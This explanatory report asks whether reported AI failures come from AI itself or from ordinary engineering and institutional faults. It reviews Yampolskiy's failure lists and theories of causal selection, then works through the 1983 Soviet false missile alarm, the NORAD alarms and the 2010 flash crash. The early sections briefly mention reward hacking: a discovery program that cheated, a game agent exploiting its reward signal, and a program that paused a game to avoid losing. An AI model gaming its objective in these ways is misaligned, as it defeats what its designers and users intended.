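# Are AI failures specific to AI, or ordinary failures of engineering and institutions?

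## The dispute and how to judge it

An "AI failure" is an accident, error or embarrassment that somebody blames on artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and journalists have collected such events for about a decade, including a chatbot that turned abusive, a false missile alarm and a factory robot that killed a man. People disagree about whether AI is to blame. Some see the events as early evidence of how intelligent machines go wrong. Others see a faulty sensor, a bad trading rule or a careless police force, and think the term "AI" distracts from what needs fixing. The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on the cause people identify, such as retraining the software if they blame the software or hiring if they blame the staffing.

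Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compiled one of the earlier lists of AI failures in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The list has sixteen entries, dated from 1959 to 2016. The earliest is the General Problem Solver, a reasoning program that could not solve real-world problems. Later entries include a discovery program of 1982 that found a way to cheat, the Soviet missile-warning false alarm of 1983 and the stock market crash of May 2010. Ten of the sixteen date from 2015 and 2016, including image-tagging software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a patrol robot that ran into a child, a fatal crash of a self-driving car, and a champion-level Go program that lost one game.

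Yampolskiy published the material in the journal *Foresight* as *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018, in print 2019) and called it a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. A version for general readers, Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, has twenty entries. The additions include a medical system that classed patients with asthma as lower risk and a game-playing agent that exploited its reward signal to win without finishing the course. Yampolskiy also predicted from the list that failures will become more frequent and more serious.

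He wanted to record only "failures of intended intelligence", meaning mistakes that come from the ability the designers built the system to have. He wrote that most of the many AI failures reported in the media turn out on closer examination to have other causes, and in the Mind Matters version he named bugs in code and mistakes in design. He excluded hacking and other deliberate causes. He also excluded accidents with ordinary software and industrial robots, because they were "not a direct consequence of particulars of intelligence".

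Several entries do not pass this filter. Yampolskiy sets industrial robots aside, but he lists a robot for grabbing car parts that grabbed and killed a worker in 2015. He gives the 1983 alarm one line and a link to Wikipedia, without explaining how intelligence was involved. He attributes the 2010 crash to "complex AI stock trading software", but his footnote links to a Gawker article about a program that predicts reoffending, which he also cites for a later entry. The Go program and the General Problem Solver pass because their intelligence did fall short, but a lost game harms nobody and hardly counts as an accident. Other entries clearly pass, such as the neural networks that, without any bug, identified phantom objects in images of noise.

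A deeper problem is that the filter removes design mistakes, yet Yampolskiy's examples of genuine AI failure include "poorly-designed utility functions". A utility function states numerically what a system should maximise. One program that had to avoid losing a game paused the game. Somebody had designed the objective badly, and the system searched for ways to satisfy it and found one that nobody wanted. This was both a design mistake and a failure of intended intelligence, and the filter has no rule for such cases.

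Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, tried to bring more order. They sort failures along four dimensions:

- **Consequences:** what kind of harm followed (physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural), and whether it fell on individuals, corporations or communities.
- **Agency:** how far people intended the failure, from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious. "Negligent" here means that nobody foresaw the failure but somebody could have.
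- **Preventability:** from trivially preventable to unpreventable.
- **Lifecycle stage:** where the fault entered, from the first concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning.

They concede that their codes for agency and preventability are partly subjective, but the codes are still revealing. They code the case of the robot that killed the car worker as negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and a fault of design, which is close to what the 2016 filter should have removed. They code the 2010 crash as both "accidental" and "malicious", though the earlier list had ruled out deliberate causes.

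None of the four dimensions records whether AI contributed to a failure. Scott and Yampolskiy address this when selecting cases, by asking whether the software that failed applied intelligence "in even the narrowest sense", but they apply this test loosely. Their examples include the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, a digital exchange that lost $137 million because the only person with the master password died, and a design flaw in Intel chips, although they declare hardware outside their scope. They admit that some cases may look indistinguishable from ordinary software failures, but defend them as close enough to AI to show how AI might fail. That is a reasonable motive for including them in a study of warning signs, but it makes the collection a poor basis for counting how often AI causes harm.

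### Four places to put the blame

Blaming AI itself makes most sense where nobody can point to a broken part. In an often-repeated story, a vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead. Every line of such a program may run exactly as written. The fault is in what the system learned, which nobody wrote and its makers may be unable to read. Databases of AI incidents, which collect events where someone alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm or near harm, can record AI itself as the cause. The AI Incident Database, for example, has an entry on a Palestinian man whom police arrested after Facebook mistranslated his post. It lists the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional".

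David Parnas, a software engineer who learned about AI from some of the field's founders, blames careless engineering. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, he recalls teachers with a "Try it and fix it" attitude to programming, and an early thesis that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer". He once tested a 1967 doctoral project, a program that answered typed questions about drawings, and made it fail repeatedly. The supervisor, Herbert Simon, replied that the program was not designed for antagonistic users.

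Parnas allows rules of thumb in a program where they choose among acceptable answers, or where they speed up a search that will settle the matter either way. He calls any other use of them untrustworthy programming, and he thinks the term "AI" hides the mechanism an engineer ought to inspect. His view that neural networks could perform only simple tasks has not held up, but his complaint about method does not depend on it. He also writes that programs that learn may err because their experience was incomplete or biased, and may fail in unusual situations. This concedes, perhaps unintentionally, that some failures come from the learning methods themselves. An engineer who ships such a program untested is careless, but the risk he neglects comes from AI.

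Institutional failure concerns who bought the system, who removed the checks around it and who was supposed to monitor it. An entry in Tech.co's *AI Gone Wrong*, a running list of AI errors, shows how easily an institutional failure can be classed as an AI error. Ford laid off engineers to make room for AI, then rehired some of them to fix its AI systems' mistakes. Charles Poon, a vice president, conceded that the company had "mistakenly" expected AI and adjusted design requirements to produce a high-quality product by themselves. The AI systems made the errors, but managers had laid off the people who knew how to correct them.

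The remaining view is that these events show the ordinary risk of any powerful technology. Its defenders can draw on Yampolskiy's general law that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". The law is about as true of bridges or bank vaults, and Yampolskiy himself says that every security system eventually fails. The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about system accidents in complex industrial plants. In these accidents, parts that may each have worked as specified combine to do harm.

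These attributions are largely compatible, even if they compete for headlines. Scott and Yampolskiy mention a fatal crash in which an Uber car's software dismissed a pedestrian as a false positive, because reacting to too many real false positives had made the ride jerky. The perception system's many false alarms were an AI problem, tuning it to ignore more of them was an engineering decision, and putting the car on the road in that state was the company's decision. A full account of the death needs all three. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) accept this in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, which combines theories of accidents in complex organisations with an assessment of the risks peculiar to AI, and examines the properties of the system around an accident instead of looking for a root cause. Yampolskiy, who wrote the best-known entries under "AI itself", therefore also uses the tools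 of people who call AI accidents ordinary.

### What counts as an AI system

Part of the dispute is over the definition of AI. Parnas complains that in fifty years he has not heard a scientific definition of artificial intelligence. Scott and Yampolskiy call it a shifting term, and note that fewer vendors claim to sell AI when the field is out of fashion. They quote John McCarthy, one of its pioneers: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." The shifting definition affects lists of failures that cover sixty years, because an entry may have counted as AI at the time but not now, or the reverse.

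Definitions of an AI system range from narrow to broad. In the narrow sense, it is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from a search through possible solutions, so nobody specified the behaviour directly. In the broad sense, it is any software that makes decisions automatically. Yampolskiy writes that, on the most extreme reading of the broad sense, any program with an "if statement" is a form of narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

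A programmer might write a trading rule that sells a thousand shares if the price falls two percent within a minute. In the broad sense this rule is an AI system, and a panic it helps to start is an AI failure, but in the narrow sense it is ordinary code. If the firm had instead used a program to search ten years of prices for the most profitable threshold, and the program had settled on two percent, the rule would behave the same way and do the same damage. It would now count as AI in the narrow sense too, because a program derived the threshold from data. Anyone who says that AI did or did not cause a crash therefore has to say which sense they mean. The origin of the threshold also matters somewhat in practice, because a person who chose it can at least explain the choice.

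### How people pick a cause

People who agree on the definition and the facts may still disagree about the cause, because an accident depends on many conditions and people usually name one. Philosophers call picking out one condition as the cause "causal selection".

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) starts with a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, because the house would not have burned without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie argues that the experts mean the short-circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, which he calls an inus condition. In symbols, A is an inus condition of a result P if, for some X and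 some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. Here P is the fire, A is the short-circuit, X is the inflammable material together with the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler, and Y covers all the other ways the house might have caught fire. Someone who says that A caused P is therefore claiming that A and X were present and that the other possible causes in Y were absent.

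Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the later form of the theory, which replaces "necessary" with "non-redundant". The change helps because another spark might have had the same effect. The later form requires only that the rest of the set would not have been enough without a spark.

By this definition, the missing sprinkler is as much an inus condition of the fire as the short-circuit is, so the definition doesn't explain why the experts name only the short-circuit. Mackie's explanation is that every causal question has a background, which he calls the causal field. If the question is why a man developed skin cancer now, when he had not before, a dose of radiation may be the cause. But radiation cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, because everyone in that comparison was exposed.

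The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré approached the same problem through the courts. On their account, which Lipton (1992) sets out in *Causation Outside the Law*, people look at the factors without which the harm would not have happened, pick out voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as causes, and treat the rest as mere conditions. In a house fire, the arsonist's match is a cause and oxygen is a mere condition. If the fire is in a laboratory built to be free of oxygen, the oxygen is the cause. What counts as abnormal can also depend on who is asking. In one of their examples, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while a world food authority blames the government for not building up reserves. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds that experimental psychology supports both principles, abnormality and choice.

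If Hart and Honoré are right about ordinary judgment, people will blame new technology partly because it is new. When something goes wrong in an office that has been short of staff for twenty years and has just started using a learned model, people will see the model as the abnormal condition and the staff shortage as normal. Once such models are everywhere, they would seem normal too and attract less blame, even if they contributed just as much to the failure.

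Lipton thinks abnormality is the wrong test for a cause, because many normal things are causes. Old people often die of pneumonia, for example, and pneumonia is still the cause of their deaths. He proposes that a cause must make the effect significantly more likely and must mark a difference between what happened and some alternative the questioner has in mind. This is called contrastive explanation, and it answers questions of the form "why this rather than that?" The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in a year with rain. The lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than a country that had them. The peasant who blames the drought and the authority who blames the lack of reserves agree about every fact but are answering different questions.

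An invented accident shows the pattern. A dairy fills glass bottles at ten a second. A camera with a learned model inspects the empty bottles and rejects cracked ones. The developers trained the model on pictures taken under the plant's old lamps, but the plant has since installed new ones, whose glare hides some cracks. Packers at the end of the line used to inspect each full bottle by hand, until management cut their jobs. The law requires breweries to do a final scan for damaged glass but exempts dairies. A cracked bottle reaches a customer, who cuts her lip. She would not have been hurt if the model had caught the crack, if the packers had still been there, or if the law had required the scan.

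| Who asks | The comparison | The cause they name |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | The weeks before the new lamps, when the packers had already gone and the camera caught such cracks | The model's failure under the new lamps |
| The manager at head office | A sister plant with the same camera and lamps, which kept its packers | The job cuts |
| The regulator | Breweries with the same camera and lamps and no packers, which must scan every bottle | The exemption for dairies |

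Each answer is correct for its comparison, and each gives an inus condition of the injury. People who argue over which one is "the" cause are really arguing over which comparison matters. Some answers would still be wrong, such as blaming the colour of the bottle caps, since other caps would have changed nothing. People also choose comparisons with their own interests in mind, and the manager who cut the number of packers will probably prefer the engineer's.

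The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes the conditions causally relevant to a harm from the grounds for limiting legal responsibility for it. The engineer, the manager and the regulator could therefore answer every question in the table and still not know who should pay for the harm.

### Four questions for an accident

A single verdict of "AI" or "not AI" combines several comparisons, so it helps to make each one separately. The four questions below are specific to this report and are not established in the literature.

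1. Was AI present, and in which sense of the term?
2. Would a replacement have failed too, whether a person or a simpler program in the same place with the same information?
3. Does the explanation need a property peculiar to AI, such as behaviour that came out of training and that nobody specified?
4. Which remedy would have worked?

An AI system can be part of the history of an accident without being a cause of it, so its presence alone proves little. Lipton discusses a driver who speeds, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he hadn't sped, he would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. Yet nobody would call the speeding a cause, because it made a collision no more likely.

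Evidence about how a replacement for an AI system would have performed often comes from older equipment. According to Motherboard's *The Real Threat Is Machine Incompetence, Not Intelligence*, which draws on the computer scientist Alan Bundy, false alarms were common in early missile-warning systems, and flocks of birds and the moonrise set some of them off. This is a reason to doubt that false alarms began with clever software, but it cannot establish what a different system would have done on a particular night.

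The question about remedies can't rule out AI as a cause, because an ordinary safeguard can stop a failure that the AI helped cause. A sprinkler would have saved Mackie's house, but the short-circuit still caused the fire. Similarly, a final scan would have stopped the cracked bottle whatever the camera did, but the camera's model may still have contributed to the failure.

Questions 2 and 3 can both have true answers that support opposite conclusions about AI's role in the same accident. A person in the place of the dairy's camera, with a tenth of a second for each bottle, would very likely have missed the crack too, which suggests that AI made no difference. But explaining why the camera missed it requires a property of learned software. The camera's behaviour came from pictures taken under other lamps, and there was no written rule that anyone could have checked against the new lamps.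 This explanation makes AI central to the accident.

Mackie discusses a case with the same structure. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had not, the head of their organisation would have sent others to do it. Mackie still counts what Smith and Jones did as the cause, because the crime came about through their actions. A dairy deciding whether to go back to human inspectors needs to know that a person would have missed the crack too, but this doesn't help the developer of the camera, who needs to know about the lamps.

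## The false nuclear alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. There had been no launch, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker that night, decided that the alarm was false. The alarm is on Yampolskiy's list of AI failures. The four questions are hard to answer in this case because published accounts describe the software only in outline.

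### The night in the bunker

Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond. The Soviet military built the Oko ("eye") satellites to double that time by detecting missiles at launch, and put them on combat duty in 1982. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that each satellite had a telescope with a mirror about 50 centimetres wide and an infrared sensor to detect a missile's exhaust. The satellite sent its images in real time to computers at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow where Petrov was on duty.

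The exhaust is bright enough to detect easily, but sunlit clouds are bright too. Oko's designers dealt with this mainly by positioning the satellites to view the American missile fields from the side, along the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. According to *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994), the satellite must be no higher above the horizon, as seen from the missile, than an angle α, where cos α = (R + h) / (R + H). R is the Earth's radius (6,378 km), h is the height of the highest clouds and H is the height at which the missile's engine burns out. With clouds up to 10 km and burnout at 200 km, α is about 14 degrees. Below that angle, the satellite's line of sight past the missile clears the clouds.

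Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct what happened next. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up, and was watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. An alarm went off in the bunker as the system reported one launch, then a second, and eventually five. Press accounts collected in the AI Incident Database describe the word "LAUNCH" in large red letters. In 2013, thirty years after the alarm, Petrov recalled to the BBC that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but Forden and colleagues do not mention the rating.

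Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning before passing it to the main early-warning command. The warnings may also have gone automatically to the General Staff, because Petrov remembered its officers calling him for information. He believed that the United States would start a war with a massive strike rather than five missiles. According to a Los Angeles Times obituary in the same database entry, he also relied on ground radar's inability to confirm a launch. This was weak evidence, since the radars would not yet have detected real missiles either. He told his commander that the system was giving false information, though he was not at all certain of it.

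Petrov's main argument depended partly on luck. The number of reported missiles depended on how many patches of cloud caught the light, and fifty would have been harder to dismiss than five. But the argument also fitted the system's purpose. Podvig writes that the Soviet military required Oko to detect a large-scale attack, not isolated launches, and gave early warning a rather limited role in its nuclear operations. Forden and colleagues say it is unclear how launch authority was arranged at the time. Popular accounts in which Petrov alone prevented a war therefore go beyond the evidence.

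### Sunlight on clouds

The accepted explanation is that the satellite's sensor detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above Malmstrom. The designers had chosen a grazing viewing angle to suppress such reflections. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, and light that leaves them at a grazing angle crosses so much air that little of it reaches the satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight directly towards the sensor. If the clouds were also high, less air lay above them to absorb the light. In those conditions, the chosen angle made the sunlight reaching the sensor far stronger.

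The role of sunlight is well supported. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom pointed straight at the sun when the alarm went off, which would be a remarkable coincidence if sunlight had nothing to do with it. They call the role of the clouds a "guess". They find some confirmation in the backup satellite that the Soviet Union added over the Atlantic in 1984, which had a different view of the same missile fields. But Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered orbital positions for such satellites in 1981, so the plan may have had little to do with the alarm.

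Podvig also writes that people later attributed the alarm to software "unable to cope with sun reflections properly". He refers readers to a paper by Forden for an analysis of the incident, so this is hardly an independent finding. Neither account cites a technical report by the Soviet investigators. Petrov believed that those investigators tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service.

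### What the detection software was

No published source gives the rule Oko's software used to classify a bright spot as a missile. The best clue comes from Podvig, who explained in a 1994 article that picking out a missile against the Earth takes "quite sophisticated signal processing", and that a suitable viewing angle removes the need for it. This suggests a fairly simple program that looked for bright infrared points where the background should have been dark.

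The American satellites of the time did something closer to pattern recognition. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, explain that the system compared each infrared signal with those seen earlier from Soviet missiles, and that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. In 1979 American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about non-threatening sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and 78 more about detections that might have been threats.

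Oko's software was AI only in the broad sense, because it decided automatically what to report as a launch. There is no evidence that it learned from data or came out of an automated search, as the narrow sense requires. In the AI Incident Database, one annotator noted that "The system was not AI", while an automatic classification listed AI as the main cause.

### Two American false alarms

The United States had two serious false alarms of its own in the years just before 1983. Both began with computers rather than sensors. The computers belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that collected warning data in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

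On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, calls this a distortion. Staff were using simulated attack data to test the computers, and the data got into the live warning display in a way NORAD could not later reproduce. Four months later, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

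The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a failed chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, in a device that prepared the messages for transmission, began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

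Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screens had shown no missiles because they got their data by another route, which also meant that nobody there could see what NORAD was sending out.

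The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, investigated both alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributed the 1979 alarm to test data that staff had accidentally fed into the live system, and the 1980 alarm to a faulty component and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. GAO judged both kinds of failure preventable. By then, NORAD had built a separate test facility for $16 million, changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing warnings.

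### Whether the organisations learned

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treats these alarms as "normal accidents", Perrow's other name for system accidents. He criticises the organisations involved more harshly than the auditors did. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the false warnings were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. Officials blamed a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, were reluctant to learn from mistakes, and persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

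The declassified papers give him a good deal of support. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the State Department wrongly told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. In the Department of Defense memorandum *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the chip had already put thousands of false missiles on two displays for a few seconds on 28 May. NORAD began investigating, but the fault was still there on 3 June. Technicians then installed a program to catch the error, but it failed to stop a third alarm on 6 June. Brown promised Carter that the department would be "brutally honest internally" while it made repairs with "a minimum of publicity".

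Some of the record counts against Sagan. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had apparently learned something from November, and it eventually built the test facility. The GAO found its plans for replacing the computers logical and reasoned. But the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony from September 1985, reported that false events were still occurring.

Officials replied to such criticism that the safeguards had held. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people evaluated the faulty data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. Starting the bombers' engines was a precaution, and an attack would have required many further decisions. This describes the events fairly but is weaker as a forecast, because if the safeguards had ever failed completely, there might be no one left to report it. The American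 alarms also came when no crisis made an attack seem likely. In March 1980 a Soviet training launch of four missiles had also led to a threat conference, and Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with such a test.

The safeguards also differed between the two countries. In a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, Forden compared four false alerts and found that in three of them leaders knew from reliable satellites that no attack was under way. In 1983 the satellites caused the error. Petrov had no better instrument, so he had to rely on his own judgment until radar could show whether missiles were coming.

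### The four questions applied

| | Soviet alarm, 1983 | Test data, 1979 | Failed chip, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AI present? | In the broad sense only, on present evidence | In the broad sense only | In the broad sense only, and the faulty part made no decisions |
| Would a replacement have failed too? | Another simple brightness detector, very likely; a person shown the same points of light, perhaps | Probably, if it had received the same realistic data as live | Yes, since its results would have passed through the same chip |
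| Does the explanation need a property peculiar to AI? | None that anyone has identified | No | No |
| Which remedy would have worked? | A second viewing angle, or a filter for reflections | A separate test computer | Checks on outgoing messages |

The question about a replacement is the hardest to answer for 1983. Petrov outperformed the software, but he was doing a different job. The software judged points of light, while he judged whether an attack with five missiles made sense. Nobody knows how he would have judged the light alone. A better program might have done well, since the Russians later modified the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

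The answer to whether properties peculiar to AI contributed to the false alarm could change if Russia published the code and it showed that engineers had fitted the detection rule automatically to recordings of earlier launches. Even then, the rule's origin would help explain the false alarm only if a rule written by hand would not have classified the reflections as launches.

### The best case for calling it an AI failure

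A defender of Yampolskiy's list can accept all this and still argue that Oko failed in the way AI systems do. Its software was a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories, in this case missile and no missile. A combination of sun, cloud and viewing angle that its designers had not foreseen caused it to give the wrong answer five times, apparently with high confidence, and a person had only minutes to overrule it. Learned classifiers fail in a similar way when conditions change, as the dairy's camera did under its new lamps. On this view, it hardly matters whether people wrote the rule or a machine learned it, because anyone who relies on a classifier to raise an alarm faces the same danger.

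The designers chose the viewing angle partly because of sunlight, and Podvig explains that overlapping coverage by several satellites made it less likely that sunlight or reflections would blind them all at once. But the designers seem to have missed that a reflection could also look like a launch. This makes the comparison with learned software closer, since developers who expect one effect of a change in conditions often miss another.

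In June 1980, people also had minutes to decide whether to believe a machine that reported missiles, but that false alarm came from a failed chip that corrupted a message. The machine had not classified anything. Hardly anyone would call a broken chip an AI failure, so the argument that the 1983 alarm was one must rest on the misclassification rather than on the time pressure or the human override.

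The difference between a faulty chip and a misclassification matters in practice. The chip produced erratic numbers that varied from one command post to another and contradicted every sensor, so officers could reject them by comparing screens. A misclassification starts at the sensor and appears on every display that depends on that sensor. The person in charge then needs either an independent instrument or, like Petrov, a reason to doubt that an attack is under way. People who build warning systems with learned classifiers therefore have good reason to study the 1983 alarm.

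But misclassification is much older than AI in the narrow sense. In October 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. In October 1979 another radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. If Oko's error counts as an AI failure because a machine misclassified a signal, so do these two errors and many of the detections that American officers dismissed in their routine conferences.

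## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down for the day, fell about 5% in five minutes and had mostly recovered half an hour later. This "flash crash" involved many trading programs, unlike the 1983 alarm, in which one program misread what its sensor had picked up. Regulators investigating the crash found no malfunction that would explain it. Yampolskiy blamed complex AI software, but the regulators focused on a much simpler program that followed a single rule.

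### From 2:32 to 3:08

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. On 30 September 2010 their staffs published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its main findings. Berman, an SEC adviser, described how the investigators reached them in a 2010 speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*.

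The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000 and traded only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and standing orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. This was hard to notice because the number of orders close to the current price, which traders could see, held steady.

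At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Press reports later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, so the program sold faster when trading sped up.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, bought some of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought the falling futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. High-frequency traders avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell too. By 2:40 there were orders to buy only 15,000 contracts, and five minutes later about 1,000. According to the joint report, high-frequency traders accounted for about half of all trading in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13. They traded more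 than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another in what the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato, and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. It activates when a chain of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level) would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. When the market reopened with an auction, the price stabilised and then rose. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though the fall might have ended then anyway.

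The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was recovering. Heavy selling therefore did not push the price down once buyers had returned.

Many individual shares reached their lowest prices only after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny or less. Berman's colleagues interviewed the firms that had stopped buying and found that many had reached their own risk limits or could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or data errors. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point, and Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying was missing at that price. Within the next minute the shares were down 36%, and they then rose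 by more than a quarter in five minutes. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the joint report, highlights a feedback loop. The program's first sales raised trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

A made-up example shows what the loop depends on. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens, and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. Intermediaries pass on the contracts it sells, so each one changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, the total volume is 10,000 + *mS*, so in the next minute it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + *mS*).

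| Minute | Contracts sold, no reselling (*m* = 1) | Some reselling (*m* = 5) | Frantic reselling (*m* = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |
| Long run | 989 | 1,636 | Grows until the order runs out |

The selling levels off as long as 0.09 × *m* is less than 1, which means that each contract changes hands no more than 11 times a minute. Without reselling, selling under the rule barely speeds up. The danger requires both the rule and a market where other programs resell contracts very quickly.

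The CME objected to the emphasis on the fund company. In a reply that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduced, it pointed out that the company made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. This is good evidence that the company's own sales did not push the price down alone. But it is compatible with the feedback loop, because the rule set sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, which is only 4.5% of the current minute's if volume doubles every minute. Berman also denied that the individual sales coincided with every fall in price. He argued that the order caused harm over several minutes by changing how other traders behaved.

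### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers used behaviour on the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, meaning accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. An intermediary's closing position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its holdings during the day had to stay very close to that closing position. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers.

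They then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second, and tested whether the relationship changed while the price was collapsing. They found that it changed for the Market Makers but found no significant overall change for the High Frequency Traders. The 16 High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. As the price fell, long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The intermediaries could not have absorbed that many without behaving quite differently from usual.

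This result is evidence against the popular story that high-frequency programs malfunctioned, but they may still have contributed to the crash. They sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. Their usual trading included buying or selling just ahead of price changes, at the expense of slower traders, and this continued during the crash. Trading that is harmless in a calm market may do a lot of harm when buyers are scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues make no causal claim, since prices and holdings affect each other, and their data leave out orders that never led to a trade.

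In share trading, Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms took about as much liquidity as they supplied that day. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m., they became net sellers along with the rest of the market. He concluded that they had not directly caused the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 police in London arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His main program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer, and moved them with the price so that hardly anybody could accept them. Other traders and their programs therefore received market data that made it look as if many people were waiting to sell.

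According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for over 4 hours and 25 minutes on the day of the crash. Its orders totaled as much as $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He spent four months in jail and was later sentenced to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

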